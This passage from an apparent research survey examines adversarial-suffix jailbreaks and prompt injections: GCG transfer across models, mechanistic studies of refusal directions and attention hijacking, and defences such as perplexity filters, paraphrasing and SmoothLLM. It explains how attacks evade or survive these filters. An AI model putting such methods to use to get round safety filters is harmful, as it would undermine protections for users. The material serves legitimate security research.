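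GCG also optimized a prefix as well as a suffix, with 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it. The search ran for 800 steps on Qwen3 4B and aimed to make the model begin its response with an affirmative sentence about the action. Some injections targeted a single task, and others were universal, optimized over 18 combinations of user task and attack. For the transfer test, Hofer and colleagues used 20 such combinations and kept only injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3 4B. This avoids the problem with the Llama 2 13B suffixes, which had barely worked on the model they were optimized on.

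| Tested model | Single-task injections | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 2% | below 2% |

Within the Qwen family, the injections kept a substantial part of their effect even on a model nearly 60 times larger, and the universal ones transferred better than the single-task ones. They almost always failed on models outside the family. The success rates within the family include cases where the bare instruction would have worked without optimized tokens. On Qwen3 4B, the bare instruction succeeded roughly 25% of the time in the simulated Slack workspace, 20% in the banking tasks, and close to zero in the other two environments.

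Suffixes don't always transfer between models in the same family. In *Snare* (2026), the success rate of suffixes that worked well on a model dropped to zero on versions of that model adapted with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. *Snare* is about a defence, so its result may not hold for ordinary fine-tuning.

These injection rates measure something different from jailbreak rates. A hidden instruction to send an email doesn't have to overcome training against harmful answers, but it must get the agent to call the right tool with the right details. Hofer and colleagues also ran TAP directly against GPT-5, using its replies to improve the injections. This direct attack succeeded in about 5% of trials, compared with less than 1% for the transferred GCG text. Over four separate attempts, the universal version of TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of the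 task combinations.

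## Measurements inside models of how suffixes work and why they transfer

Success rates don't show how suffixes work, so researchers have recorded a model's activations while it processes a suffix, or changed the activations and observed the effect on the reply. Most of these experiments use one model at a time, so they reveal more about why a suffix works on many requests than about why it transfers to other models.

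### Movement along the refusal direction

On each of four models, Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times, with different random seeds, for each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench. This produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 pairs of suffix and new request per model.

For each pair, they compared the model's activation at the end of the user's instruction with and without the suffix. Call these activations $a_s$ and $a_0$, and let $r$ be the refusal direction. They calculated three quantities:

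$$c = a_0 \cdot r, \qquad d = a_0 \cdot r - a_s \cdot r, \qquad o = \big\lVert (a_s - p(a_s)) - (a_0 - p(a_0)) \big\rVert .$$

The refusal connectivity $c$ measures how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. The suffix push $d$ is how much the suffix lowers that value. The orthogonal shift $o$ is the size of the change in all other directions, because the formula subtracts $p(a)$, the part of $a$ that lies along $r$.

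As a two-dimensional example, let $r = (1, 0)$ and let the request's activation be (5, 2), so its refusal connectivity is 5. A suffix that moves the activation to (1, 5) has a push of 4 and an orthogonal shift of 3. A suffix that moves it to (4, 9) has a push of 1 and an orthogonal shift of 7. The second suffix changes the activation more but leaves most of the refusal signal in place.

To relate these quantities to success, Ball and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects logistic regression. It predicts the log-odds that suffix $j$ works on request $i$:

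$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 c_i + \beta_2 d_{ij} + \beta_3 o_{ij} + \cdots + u_i + w_j .$$

The dots stand for products of the features, which let the effect of one depend on the value of another. The terms $u_i$ and $w_j$ allow for requests that yield to almost any suffix and for suffixes that work on almost any request. Without these terms, the regression would treat the 990,000 pairs as independent experiments, although they involve only 100 requests and 10,000 suffixes. One unit of each feature is one standard deviation, so the coefficients are comparable:

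| Feature | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the features | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |

The coefficient of 3.05 for Qwen means that one more standard deviation of push multiplies the odds of success by $e^{3.05}$, or about 21. For a suffix with a 5% chance of working on a request, the odds rise from 0.053 to 1.11, a chance of about 53%. This calculation holds the other terms fixed, with the other two features at their averages. If the orthogonal shift is one standard deviation above average, the coefficient for push falls to 2.14, and the same 5% chance rises only to 31%.

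A large coefficient can occur with few successes. On Llama 2, the coefficient is even higher than on Qwen, but a typical suffix with average features has only a 0.06% chance of working on a typical request. Increasing push by one standard deviation raises this chance to about 2%. On Qwen, the same change raises it from 3% to 39%.

Push has the largest coefficient on every model except Vicuna, where connectivity matters more. But the role of connectivity is less clear than the table suggests, because it had a significant effect only on Vicuna when Ball and colleagues used it as the only feature. The combined regression holds push constant, and two requests with the same push but different connectivity end up with different amounts of refusal signal, since $a_s \cdot r = c - d$. Some of the effect of connectivity is therefore the effect of push in another form, since both matter through how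 much of the refusal signal remains.

The estimated effect of the orthogonal shift also depends on the analysis. When the shift is analyzed alone, larger values are associated with more success on all four models, but in the combined regression its effect is small, and it is negative on two models.

The importance of push is not very surprising, because Arditi and colleagues had already shown that erasing the refusal direction stops refusals. A suffix that works should therefore usually lower the activation along that direction. The regression estimates how closely this drop is associated with success. On Llama 3.2, the features explain only 19% of the variation, so other factors must account for most of the differences between successes and failures.

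### The weak role of similar requests

Ball and colleagues tested whether a suffix made for one request works best on similar requests. They measured the similarity between the two requests in each pair, first with the target model's own activations and then with a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences.

A suffix that worked on one request was more likely to work on a similar one, but the effect was small. When a separate model measured similarity, an increase of one standard deviation would raise a 5% chance of success to about 6% on Qwen, where the effect was strongest. When similarity was measured from the target model's own activations, the same increase would raise a 5% chance to about 9% on Qwen but have almost no effect on Vicuna. Neither measure explained more than 5% of the variation on any model.

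The target's activations may predict better because they come from the layer where Ball and colleagues measured the refusal direction, so they also reflect how the model responds to the danger in a request. In any case, a universal suffix does not seem to depend much on the subject of the request it was made for.

### Small gains from changing the search

Ball and colleagues also changed GCG's loss to reward push, to test whether push causes success, which a regression can't show. They made 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests on Llama 3.2 1B and tried every suffix on all 20. The success rate was 1.38% (552 of 40,000 attempts) with the ordinary loss and 2.14% (855) at the best of six settings. At the two highest settings, it was below 1.38%.

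In a smaller test with 2,000 suffix-request pairs, rewarding the orthogonal shift raised successes from only 29 (1.45%) to 53 (2.65%) at best. In both tests, one pair in 20 matched a suffix with the request it was made for, so the success rates do not measure transfer alone.

The gain from push is about 55% in relative terms but less than one percentage point in absolute terms. This supports a causal role for push but is of little practical use to an attacker. This particular loss may explain the small gain. Huang and colleagues' refusal term, which covers every layer, helped far more on a different Llama model.

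Ball and colleagues also had Vicuna rephrase the requests and found that versions with lower refusal connectivity were only slightly easier to attack. The correlation between the change in connectivity and the change in success was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so connectivity explained at most about 3% of the variation.

### The route from the suffix to the reply

Push describes the result of adding a suffix, but not how the suffix produces it. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced the effect through attention, the part of a language model that lets one token take in information from earlier ones. The chat template places tokens between the suffix and the reply, so a suffix can influence the reply either directly, when the reply's tokens attend to it, or through the template tokens.

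Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly studied Gemma 2 2B. They ran GCG separately on 300 requests and also kept some unfinished suffixes from the searches. They tested the resulting 1,200 suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of these requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

The researchers then took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one route at a time by preventing certain tokens from attending to the suffix in any layer. Nearly every attack failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix. Blocking the other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening of the reply, only occasionally made an attack fail.

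Ben-Tov and colleagues tested whether blocking the template route stops attacks only because it keeps the model from beginning with "Sure". They supplied that first word themselves, and the blocked attacks still failed. When they supplied a whole affirmative opening, blocking still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffix therefore does more than produce the opening that GCG optimizes for.

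They also tested the reverse on 300 pairs of attacks, each with one success and one failure on the same request. Copying the output of the attention layers at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed. Extending the copy a few tokens into the reply helped only slightly more.

### Attention hijacking and universal suffixes

To measure the strength of the effect, Ben-Tov and colleagues split the attention output at the last template token into contributions from the earlier tokens. If $y_i$ is the contribution of token $i$ and $y$ is the total, the dominance of a group of tokens $T$ is

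$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} y_i\big) \cdot y}{\lVert y \rVert^2}.$$

The dominance scores of all tokens add up to 1. Suppose the request contributes (1, 0), the suffix contributes (3, 2), and the other tokens contribute nothing. The total is (4, 2), so the suffix has a dominance of 16/20, or 0.8, and the request has 0.2.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared GCG suffixes with random words, irrelevant facts, instructions about style and handwritten commands to comply. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had about 1.5 times the dominance of the other kinds. The request's contribution shrank at the same time. The researchers call this attention hijacking. It could plausibly explain push, because a request that contributes little to the last tokens before the reply should also contribute little to the refusal signal there. They did not measure this effect on the refusal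 signal, and they leave the relation between dominance and the known refusal directions to future work.

Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes on Gemma, the rank correlation between dominance in layer 20 and the share of requests on which a suffix worked was 0.55. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, with 100 suffixes and a neighbouring layer, it was 0.62. These moderate correlations leave much of the variation unexplained. On both models, the relation held even among attacks the model refused, so high dominance is not merely a by-product of success.

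As with push, the researchers added the mechanism to the search. A version of GCG that also rewards attention from the template tokens to the suffix, still using only one request at a time, produced suffixes that worked on more requests on average:

| Model | GCG | GCG with the attention reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11.2% | 20.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.1% | 38.6% |

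The gains on Gemma and Llama are much larger than those from rewarding push, although the two studies used different models and judges. These gains are good evidence that strong attention to the suffix helps it work on new requests.

The same mechanism suggests a defence. The model ranks the contributions that the user's tokens make to the template tokens through attention, and reduces the top 1% to a tenth of their size, without identifying which tokens form a suffix. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 attack prompts for each model, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by no more than one percentage point, and those for helpfulness by about two at most.

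Those prompts came from searches on the undefended models. An attacker with the weights could search for new suffixes on the defended model, perhaps ones that work through many weaker contributions. The reported success rates do not include such an attack.

### Whether refusal is in one place

Cakar and colleagues used suffix searches to ask where in the network refusal is represented. Their Activation-Guided GCG drops the wanted opening and minimizes the activation along the refusal direction instead. They varied where the loss measured it, from a single token in layer 14 to every token in every layer, on the assumption that the most successful loss would reveal how widely the model represents refusal. They made one universal suffix for each version on Llama 2 7B, with 200 steps, and tested it on new harmful requests:

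| What the search minimized | Success by phrase matching | Success by HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal in one layer, at one token | 84% | 4% |
| The same, pushed below zero | 81% | 3% |
| Refusal in one layer, at all tokens | 81% | 1% |
| Refusal in all layers, at one token | 76% | 0% |
| Refusal in all layers, at all tokens | 91% | 1% |
| Ordinary GCG loss | 76% | 0% |
| Direct removal of the refusal direction | 98% | 62% |

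The widest version had the highest success rate by phrase matching, so Cakar and colleagues suggest that refusal is distributed across the network. They also mention that a wider loss may just give the search more useful gradients.

The table doesn't support a choice between the two. Phrase matching was very lenient in this paper, while HarmBench's classifier classed nearly all the suffixes as failures and ranked the narrowest version highest. Even by phrase matching, widening the loss to all tokens or all layers alone gave worse results, and only widening it to both gave better ones. With one suffix per version, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

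*AnchorRep* reaches the opposite conclusion, that the relevant structure is near the middle of the network. Its defence changes a model's representation of harmful requests at a chosen depth, and only the halfway point met the paper's criteria for safety and usefulness on all five models. But on Mistral 7B the defence worked about as well at three-eighths of the depth, and on Qwen 1.5 14B attacks rarely succeeded whichever depth was tested.

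The two papers also address different questions. One layer may be the best place to retrain a model even if refusal is visible in many others. Arditi and colleagues showed that the refusal direction at one layer can be enough to control the reply, but the model may also represent refusal elsewhere.

### How much optimization transfer needs

*AnchorRep* also reports that poorly optimized suffixes transferred better between requests than well-optimized ones. The researchers took 15 suffixes from searches on five models and tested each on Mistral with 29 requests it was not made for. Suffixes with a final loss of 1.5 or more succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. The best one, with a loss of 2.04, worked on 27 of the 29 requests. The paper attributes this pattern to long searches fitting a suffix to its own request, while unfinished searches find only what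 works in general.

This is weak evidence. The overall rate of 51.3% means that only three of the 15 suffixes were in the high-loss group. The suffixes also came from different models, and the loss is harder to lower on some models than on others, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the amount of optimization from the effect of the source model.

A second experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by stopping searches on Mistral at different points. There, more optimization helped a little:

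| GCG steps | Average loss | Success on other requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.94 | 30.0% |
| 50 | 1.88 | 32.5% |
| 100 | 1.55 | 35.0% |
| 500 | 1.06 | 36.2% |

Each row covers 80 attempts, and the top and bottom rows differ by only five successes, so the number of steps seems to have made little difference on this model. Mistral may also be a special case, since single-request suffixes worked on fewer than 1% of other requests on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B in the same study. The experiment doesn't include a success rate for requests without a suffix. If Mistral already complied with many of them, a ten-step suffix would seem to transfer well even if it had little effect.

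### From one model to another

The experiments so far explain how a suffix affects the model under study, but not why a suffix made on one model should have the same effect on another, which has different weights and often different tokens.

Of the studies of refusal and attention above, only Ball and colleagues' included transfer between models, and they analyzed only one pair. For suffixes made on Llama 3.2 1B and tried on Qwen2.5 3B, all three features had significant effects in the same directions as within Qwen. The coefficient for push was 1.34, compared with 3.05 for Qwen's own suffixes. For suffixes made on Qwen and tried on Llama 3.2, no feature had a significant effect, but very few of those suffixes worked, so there were almost no successes to include in the regression.

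The first result suggests that a transferred suffix works on Qwen in roughly the same way as suffixes optimized on Qwen. It does not explain why a search that never used Qwen found text that pushes Qwen's activations away from refusal.

One explanation for transfer is that the two models represent requests in similar ways. *AnchorRep* tested this with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which can compare models even when their activations have different lengths. CKA uses each model's activations on a set of harmful requests to make a table of how similar every request is to every other, then compares the two tables. The result is close to 1 if the models group the requests in the same way and close to 0 if the tables are unrelated.

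Among pairs of models from the same family, the rank correlation between CKA and the success of transferred suffixes was 0.91. Among pairs from different families it was −0.34, meaning that suffixes tended to transfer less well between more similar models. This is the opposite of what the explanation predicts for transfer between families, which is more surprising than transfer within a family.

Even the 0.91 correlation may have little to do with similarity. It covers 26 pairs of models, including 15 among Mistral derivatives and ten in a group around Llama. The Mistral derivatives have almost identical representations and weak refusals, while the Llama group has less uniform representations and is more resistant. The lowest average transfer rate for any Mistral pair is about 30%, and the highest for any Llama pair is 19%. This difference between the groups would produce a strong correlation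 even if similarity had no effect within either. The researchers also left out Hermes-2, a Mistral derivative that resisted suffixes from the other derivatives. The correlation was 0.78 with it included.

The target model's weakness seems to explain much of the transfer in these data. GCG never succeeded on Baichuan2 or Phi-2, but the suffixes from those failed searches had success rates of 73% and 60% on NeuralChat, a Mistral derivative. Suffixes from every other source succeeded about as often on it. NeuralChat probably complies with many of these requests whatever text follows them.

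### A defence that separates models

*AnchorRep* defends a model by making its representations of harmful requests less similar to a second model's. It trains a small set of added weights to minimise the CKA between the two models on those requests. Other terms in the loss train the model to refuse harmful requests and to behave as before on harmless ones. Training uses 30 harmful requests and no adversarial suffixes.

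The defence reduced the success rate on Mistral from 36.0% to 1.1% across about 2,000 attacks, most of them transferred from 19 other models. The success rate on the other four defended models was already below 3% without the defence, so there was little to prevent. The defence also reduced transfer between requests on Mistral from 51.3% to 1.8%. It helped less against attackers with access to the defended weights. GCG succeeded on 40% of requests to the defended Mistral, down from 76%, and an embedding-space attack succeeded on 88% of requests to the defended Vicuna, down from 94%.

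Despite this success, an ablation in the paper casts doubt on the idea that shared representations cause transfer. With the CKA term removed and the rest kept, the transferred attacks on Mistral failed completely, but refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 for the full method. Pulling the model towards refusal was therefore enough to stop the suffixes, and separating it from the other model mainly limited unnecessary refusals. Preliminary runs that moved a model away from its own original representations also reduced the attacks' success, which is hard to explain if similarity to other models was the problem.

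### Three explanations of transfer

The idea of shared features comes from image classifiers. Ball and colleagues recount earlier research which found that separately trained classifiers learn similar "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the right answer but that a small change to the image can disturb. An attack on such a pattern in one classifier also works on others that have learned it. Chat models learn from overlapping text and similar examples of refusal, so they could share weaknesses in the same way. The significant effect of push on Qwen, from suffixes made on Llama 3.2, fits this account. But it would also fit any other account in which the suffixes work, because successful suffixes should generally weaken the refusal signal.

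A second explanation is that the suffix is a garbled but meaningful instruction. Different models can read broken English to some extent, so they would respond to the same fragments. As evidence for this, Li, Yang and colleagues wrote prompts based on what suffixes appeared to mean, and those prompts succeeded. But Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes dominate attention far more than clear, handwritten commands to comply. If a suffix were only a badly written command, a clear one should have at least as much influence.

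The third explanation is that the suffix acts as a non-semantic trigger, meaning that particular tokens in a particular order have an effect regardless of what they mean. The dominance results fit this explanation better. But a trigger in one model explains transfer only if other models have the same trigger, so this explanation also needs some form of shared features. The garbled-instruction explanation does too, because it relies on a shared ability to interpret broken text. The two explanations therefore differ mainly in whether the shared weakness involves meaning.

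### What shuffling the words shows

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) directly tested meaning against surface patterns, though on a different kind of model. Jev is a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. For example, a developer might ask it whether a news story is about sports. The researchers used only these probabilities to search for short suffixes that change a correct "yes" to "no" when added to a document. They found one universal suffix for each of nine sets of documents.

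They then altered the suffixes and tried them on documents that the search had not used:

| Version of the suffix | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Original | 46% |
| Words shuffled | 0% |
| Word for the negative answer removed | 0% |
| Word for the negative answer alone | 0% |
| Word for the negative answer replaced by its opposite | 3% |
| The word "question" removed | 4% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the suffixes are surface patterns, not instructions. The shuffling result alone does not establish this, because shuffling would also destroy an ordinary instruction. It does rule out the simplest kind of trigger, in which certain words have the same effect in any order.

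Removing the word "question" from the suffixes gives better evidence about whether they work as instructions. The word isn't a command, so an instruction should still work without it. Plain commands, such as requests to output the wrong answer, also failed, never changing a correct answer in 10,240 comparisons. The researchers then told Jev, in the developer's part of the input, to ignore any instructions inside the document. If the suffixes were instructions, this warning should have weakened them. On four sets of documents it did, reducing the changed answers from 42 to 7. On the other five, it raised the suffixes' success rate to between 97% and 100%, apparently because the warning contained some of the words that the suffixes relied on.

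This is strong evidence that most of Jev's suffixes are not commands, though they can still have meaning. The most effective ones resemble a second question about whether the negative answer is correct, and Liu and colleagues think Jev treats this as evidence about the question it has to answer. Such a suffix works through both its form and its meaning, so neither of the simple explanations describes it well.

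The results also have limited bearing on jailbreaks. Jev's task involves no refusal, and the search mostly used a list of about 110 ordinary words, so the suffixes would inevitably look more like language than GCG's. The study measured transfer between tasks on the same model. One suffix changed 90% to 100% of the answers in five other tasks, but the average over all 72 combinations of suffix and new task was 18%.

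The same alterations would be more informative on GCG suffixes known to work on two chat models. Researchers could shuffle each suffix, reword it and remove single words, then measure success, push and dominance in both models. If a reworded suffix stayed effective on the second model but became much less effective on the first, the transfer would depend on meaning even if the original attack did not. If every small change made the suffix fail on both models, a shared non-semantic trigger would be the better explanation.

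## Tests of readable and unreadable suffixes against filters

GCG's suffixes are improbable as text, so a perplexity filter can block them before they reach the model. They also tend to depend on exact tokens, so rewording the prompt or changing a few characters can disable them. Researchers developed readable suffixes largely to get past perplexity filters. A suffix that passes these filters may or may not survive small changes to the text.

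### How a perplexity filter works

The defender picks a language model to compute the perplexity of each incoming prompt. This model can differ from the one that answers the prompt. The filter blocks any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

Perplexity averages over all tokens, so ordinary text dilutes a strange suffix. Take a request of 40 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by a suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 5,000. The averaging uses logarithms, and the whole prompt comes out at

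$$\exp\left(\frac{40 \ln 20 + 20 \ln 5000}{60}\right) \approx 126.$$

With a threshold of 1,000, this prompt passes. A windowed filter instead splits the prompt into windows of, say, 10 tokens and flags it if any window's perplexity exceeds the threshold. The last two windows here each have a perplexity of 5,000, so the filter catches the suffix.

A very short suffix can still evade the filter. If a window contains five suffix tokens and five tokens of the request, its perplexity is only about 316. Shorter windows reduce this dilution, but then a single rare name can set off a false alarm. Long prompts are also more prone to false alarms because they have more windows, any one of which can trigger the filter.

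### Detection and false alarms

Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter in 2023. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix, and used windows of 10 tokens. On five models of that time, the windowed filter caught all the prompts with GCG suffixes, and the whole-prompt filter caught at least 99% of them. The suffixes were so improbable that averaging them with the ordinary text of the request rarely brought the prompt below the threshold.

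Both filters also wrongly flagged some of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. The whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% of prompts on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model that did the scoring. Jain and colleagues considered these rates too high for simply blocking flagged prompts, and suggested using the filter instead to decide which prompts should go through other defences.

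*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) instead sets the threshold by its false alarm rate, so that 99.9% of ten million windows of natural text pass. At that threshold, the filter that let through the fewest GCG suffixes used eight-token windows and a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it. A threshold set on natural text may still not suit every user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), on Google's models, warns that code, web addresses and mathematics can have high perplexity without any attack.

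Jain and colleagues also tried the filters on their version of GCG with a perplexity term in the loss. With a weight of 0.1 on that term, nearly all the suffixes passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and the suffixes were hardly more effective than no suffix. Shortening them from 20 tokens to 10 raised success from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%. They attributed the poor results to the weakness of text optimizers at the time. Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN soon optimized the combined objective much better.

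### Filters against readable attacks

Readable attacks largely escape filters that measure the perplexity of the whole prompt. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025) pooled the prompts from four attacks and discarded the 20% with the highest perplexity. This removed about 80% of GCG's prompts, but no more than two of the 1,040 prompts from each of the other attacks, including AutoDAN. Because the cutoff was set relative to other attack prompts, the test doesn't measure how often the filter would block ordinary users.

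Filters that score a prompt one window at a time can still detect suffixes that whole-prompt perplexity misses. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, collected 1,012 prompts with optimized suffixes, 200 of them from GCG and the rest from methods that produce more fluent text. For comparison, they chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar spread of perplexities. They measured detection by the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless prompt, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Whole-prompt perplexity scored 0.46 to 0.51 on six models, as the matching guaranteed. The best windowed filter for each model scored 0.77 to 0.91, so many of the suffixes still contained improbable stretches. The GCG suffixes must account for part of that higher score, since the matching left them out.

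The best window length varied from one token to 15, depending on the model. To avoid choosing a length, Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep a running total,

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t),$$

where $Z_t$ measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, relative to its usual uncertainty on the system prompt. If harmless text alternates between −1 and +1, the total never exceeds 1. If a suffix holds steady at 0.5 for 20 tokens, the total reaches 10, although no single token stands out.

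This detector scored 0.82 to 0.91, better than the best window on four of the six models. On Llama 2 7B, 80% of its alarms fell inside a suffix, compared with at most 46% for the windows. But it lost its advantage in yes-or-no decisions when the researchers set the threshold without examples of the attack under test, as a defender facing a new kind of suffix would have to.

Perplexity detection is practically useless against jailbreaks written by people. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a perplexity detector on 100 such prompts, including role-plays and hypothetical scenarios, at five thresholds on six recent open models. The detector flagged none of them, which the paper counts as zero detections in 3,000 records, but those records come from the same 100 prompts.

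### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing defence uses a second model to reword each prompt before it reaches the target model. The reworded prompt should keep the meaning of the request, but it is unlikely to reproduce a string of broken tokens. In Jain and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 mostly left the suffix out.

| Target | GCG suffix | GCG suffix, paraphrased | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
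| Guanaco 7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca 7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

Paraphrasing returned each model to roughly its normal behaviour. This helped Vicuna, which usually refuses harmful requests, but did little for Alpaca, which usually complies. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary instructions by 10% to 15%.

Another of their experiments shows more directly that GCG depends on exact tokens. They split some tokens into smaller pieces without changing the text, so that "studying" might enter the model as "study" and "ing". With the best setting, GCG's success rate fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco.

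A paraphraser can preserve the meaning of a readable suffix, but that may not be enough for the attack to keep working. ASETF's suffixes lost half of their successes on Llama 2 when reworded. An attacker can also target the paraphraser. With access to the weights of a Llama 2 paraphraser, Jain and colleagues found an input that made it return a chosen string of 10 adversarial tokens exactly. They expected this to be much harder against a paraphraser whose weights are secret.

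### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, disrupt the tokens with random typing errors:

1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a fixed share of the characters in each, at random positions.
2. Run the model on every copy and judge whether each reply is a jailbreak.
3. Take a majority vote, and return one of the replies that agree with it.

One wrong letter can make the tokenizer split a word differently, which replaces tokens that GCG selected individually. People and language models can usually still read a request with a few wrong letters.

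The mathematical guarantee assumes that a suffix stops working once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. If an altered copy fails to jailbreak the model with probability $\alpha$, the defence blocks the attack with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

for $N$ copies. With 10 copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this is 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it is 0.2%. The vote amplifies whichever outcome is more likely for a single copy, so it protects well against fragile suffixes and can make matters slightly worse for robust ones.

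GCG's suffixes are fragile. When the defence swapped characters in more than six copies of the prompt, the attack's success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and about 50% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The defence has to run the model once for each copy, and it makes ordinary answers worse. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% with 20 copies and 5% of the characters changed.

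*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) tries to reduce this damage by voting over paraphrases, summaries and similar rewrites instead of misspelled copies. Neither method lowered the average success rate of the human-written jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues collected, which was 13.3% with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with the rewrites. Such prompts work through their meaning, which a few wrong letters don't destroy and a good rewrite is meant to preserve.

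SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on Microsoft's Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues attribute the increase to noise weakening a borderline model's refusals, but SmoothLLM's vote could also have amplified an existing weakness. Some of the smaller changes are probably chance. For example, the success rate on Gemma 4 rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, even though a filter can only block prompts.

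### PAIR and GCG behind the same defences

PAIR is an attack in which a language model writes a readable jailbreak, sees the target's reply and revises its attempt. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023), which introduced it, compared it with GCG on 100 requests to models that have since been superseded:

| Target | Attack | No defence | SmoothLLM | Perplexity filter |
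|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | PAIR | 88% | 39% | 81% |
| Vicuna 13B | GCG | 56% | 5% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | PAIR | 51% | 10% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 | GCG | 57% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | PAIR | 48% | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-4 | GCG | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The clearest comparison is on GPT-3.5, where the two attacks started from similar success rates and only PAIR kept any real effect. SmoothLLM still halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4, so exact wording evidently mattered for these readable prompts too. The perplexity filter removed two-thirds of PAIR's successes on GPT-3.5 but only a small share on Vicuna, a difference that is hard to explain unless the GPT-3.5 prompts were odder than usual.

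In this comparison, both attacks produced their prompts without the defences, then sent the finished prompts to the defended models. Defences tested only against such fixed attacks have generally looked stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

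### The Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack comparison

In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, Xiu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested all three defences on Llama 3 8B with 100 AdvBench requests. They compared their method with GCG, two attacks built on it (I-GCG and AdvPrefix) and COLD-Attack, the only one of the four older methods with a fluency term. The older methods all used 20-token suffixes and had 300 steps. The perplexity filter used windows of only three tokens.

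| Attack | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| I-GCG | 15% | 0% | 1% | 5% |
| AdvPrefix | 25% | 0% | 3% | 11% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

COLD-Attack kept about three-quarters of its success rate under the perplexity filter, while the success rates of the other older methods fell to zero. But under SmoothLLM and paraphrasing, it did no better than the others. Xiu and colleagues conclude that fluency is necessary but not sufficient.

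The COLD-Attack results are good evidence that readability is not sufficient for a suffix to keep working after it is changed. The method's search favors text that reads naturally and produces the wanted opening, but it doesn't test whether the text still works after a change, so a fluent result can still be easy to break. This evidence covers only one fluent method on one model, and PAIR's results suggest that other readable prompts withstand changes better.

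A suffix must be readable to pass a perplexity filter, almost by definition. The table suggests that this is not true of paraphrasing, since GCG and AdvPrefix kept higher success rates than COLD-Attack. Some of those successes may not be due to the suffix, because a paraphraser can soften a harmful request enough for Llama 3 to answer it. Paraphrasing the requests without suffixes would show how often this happens.

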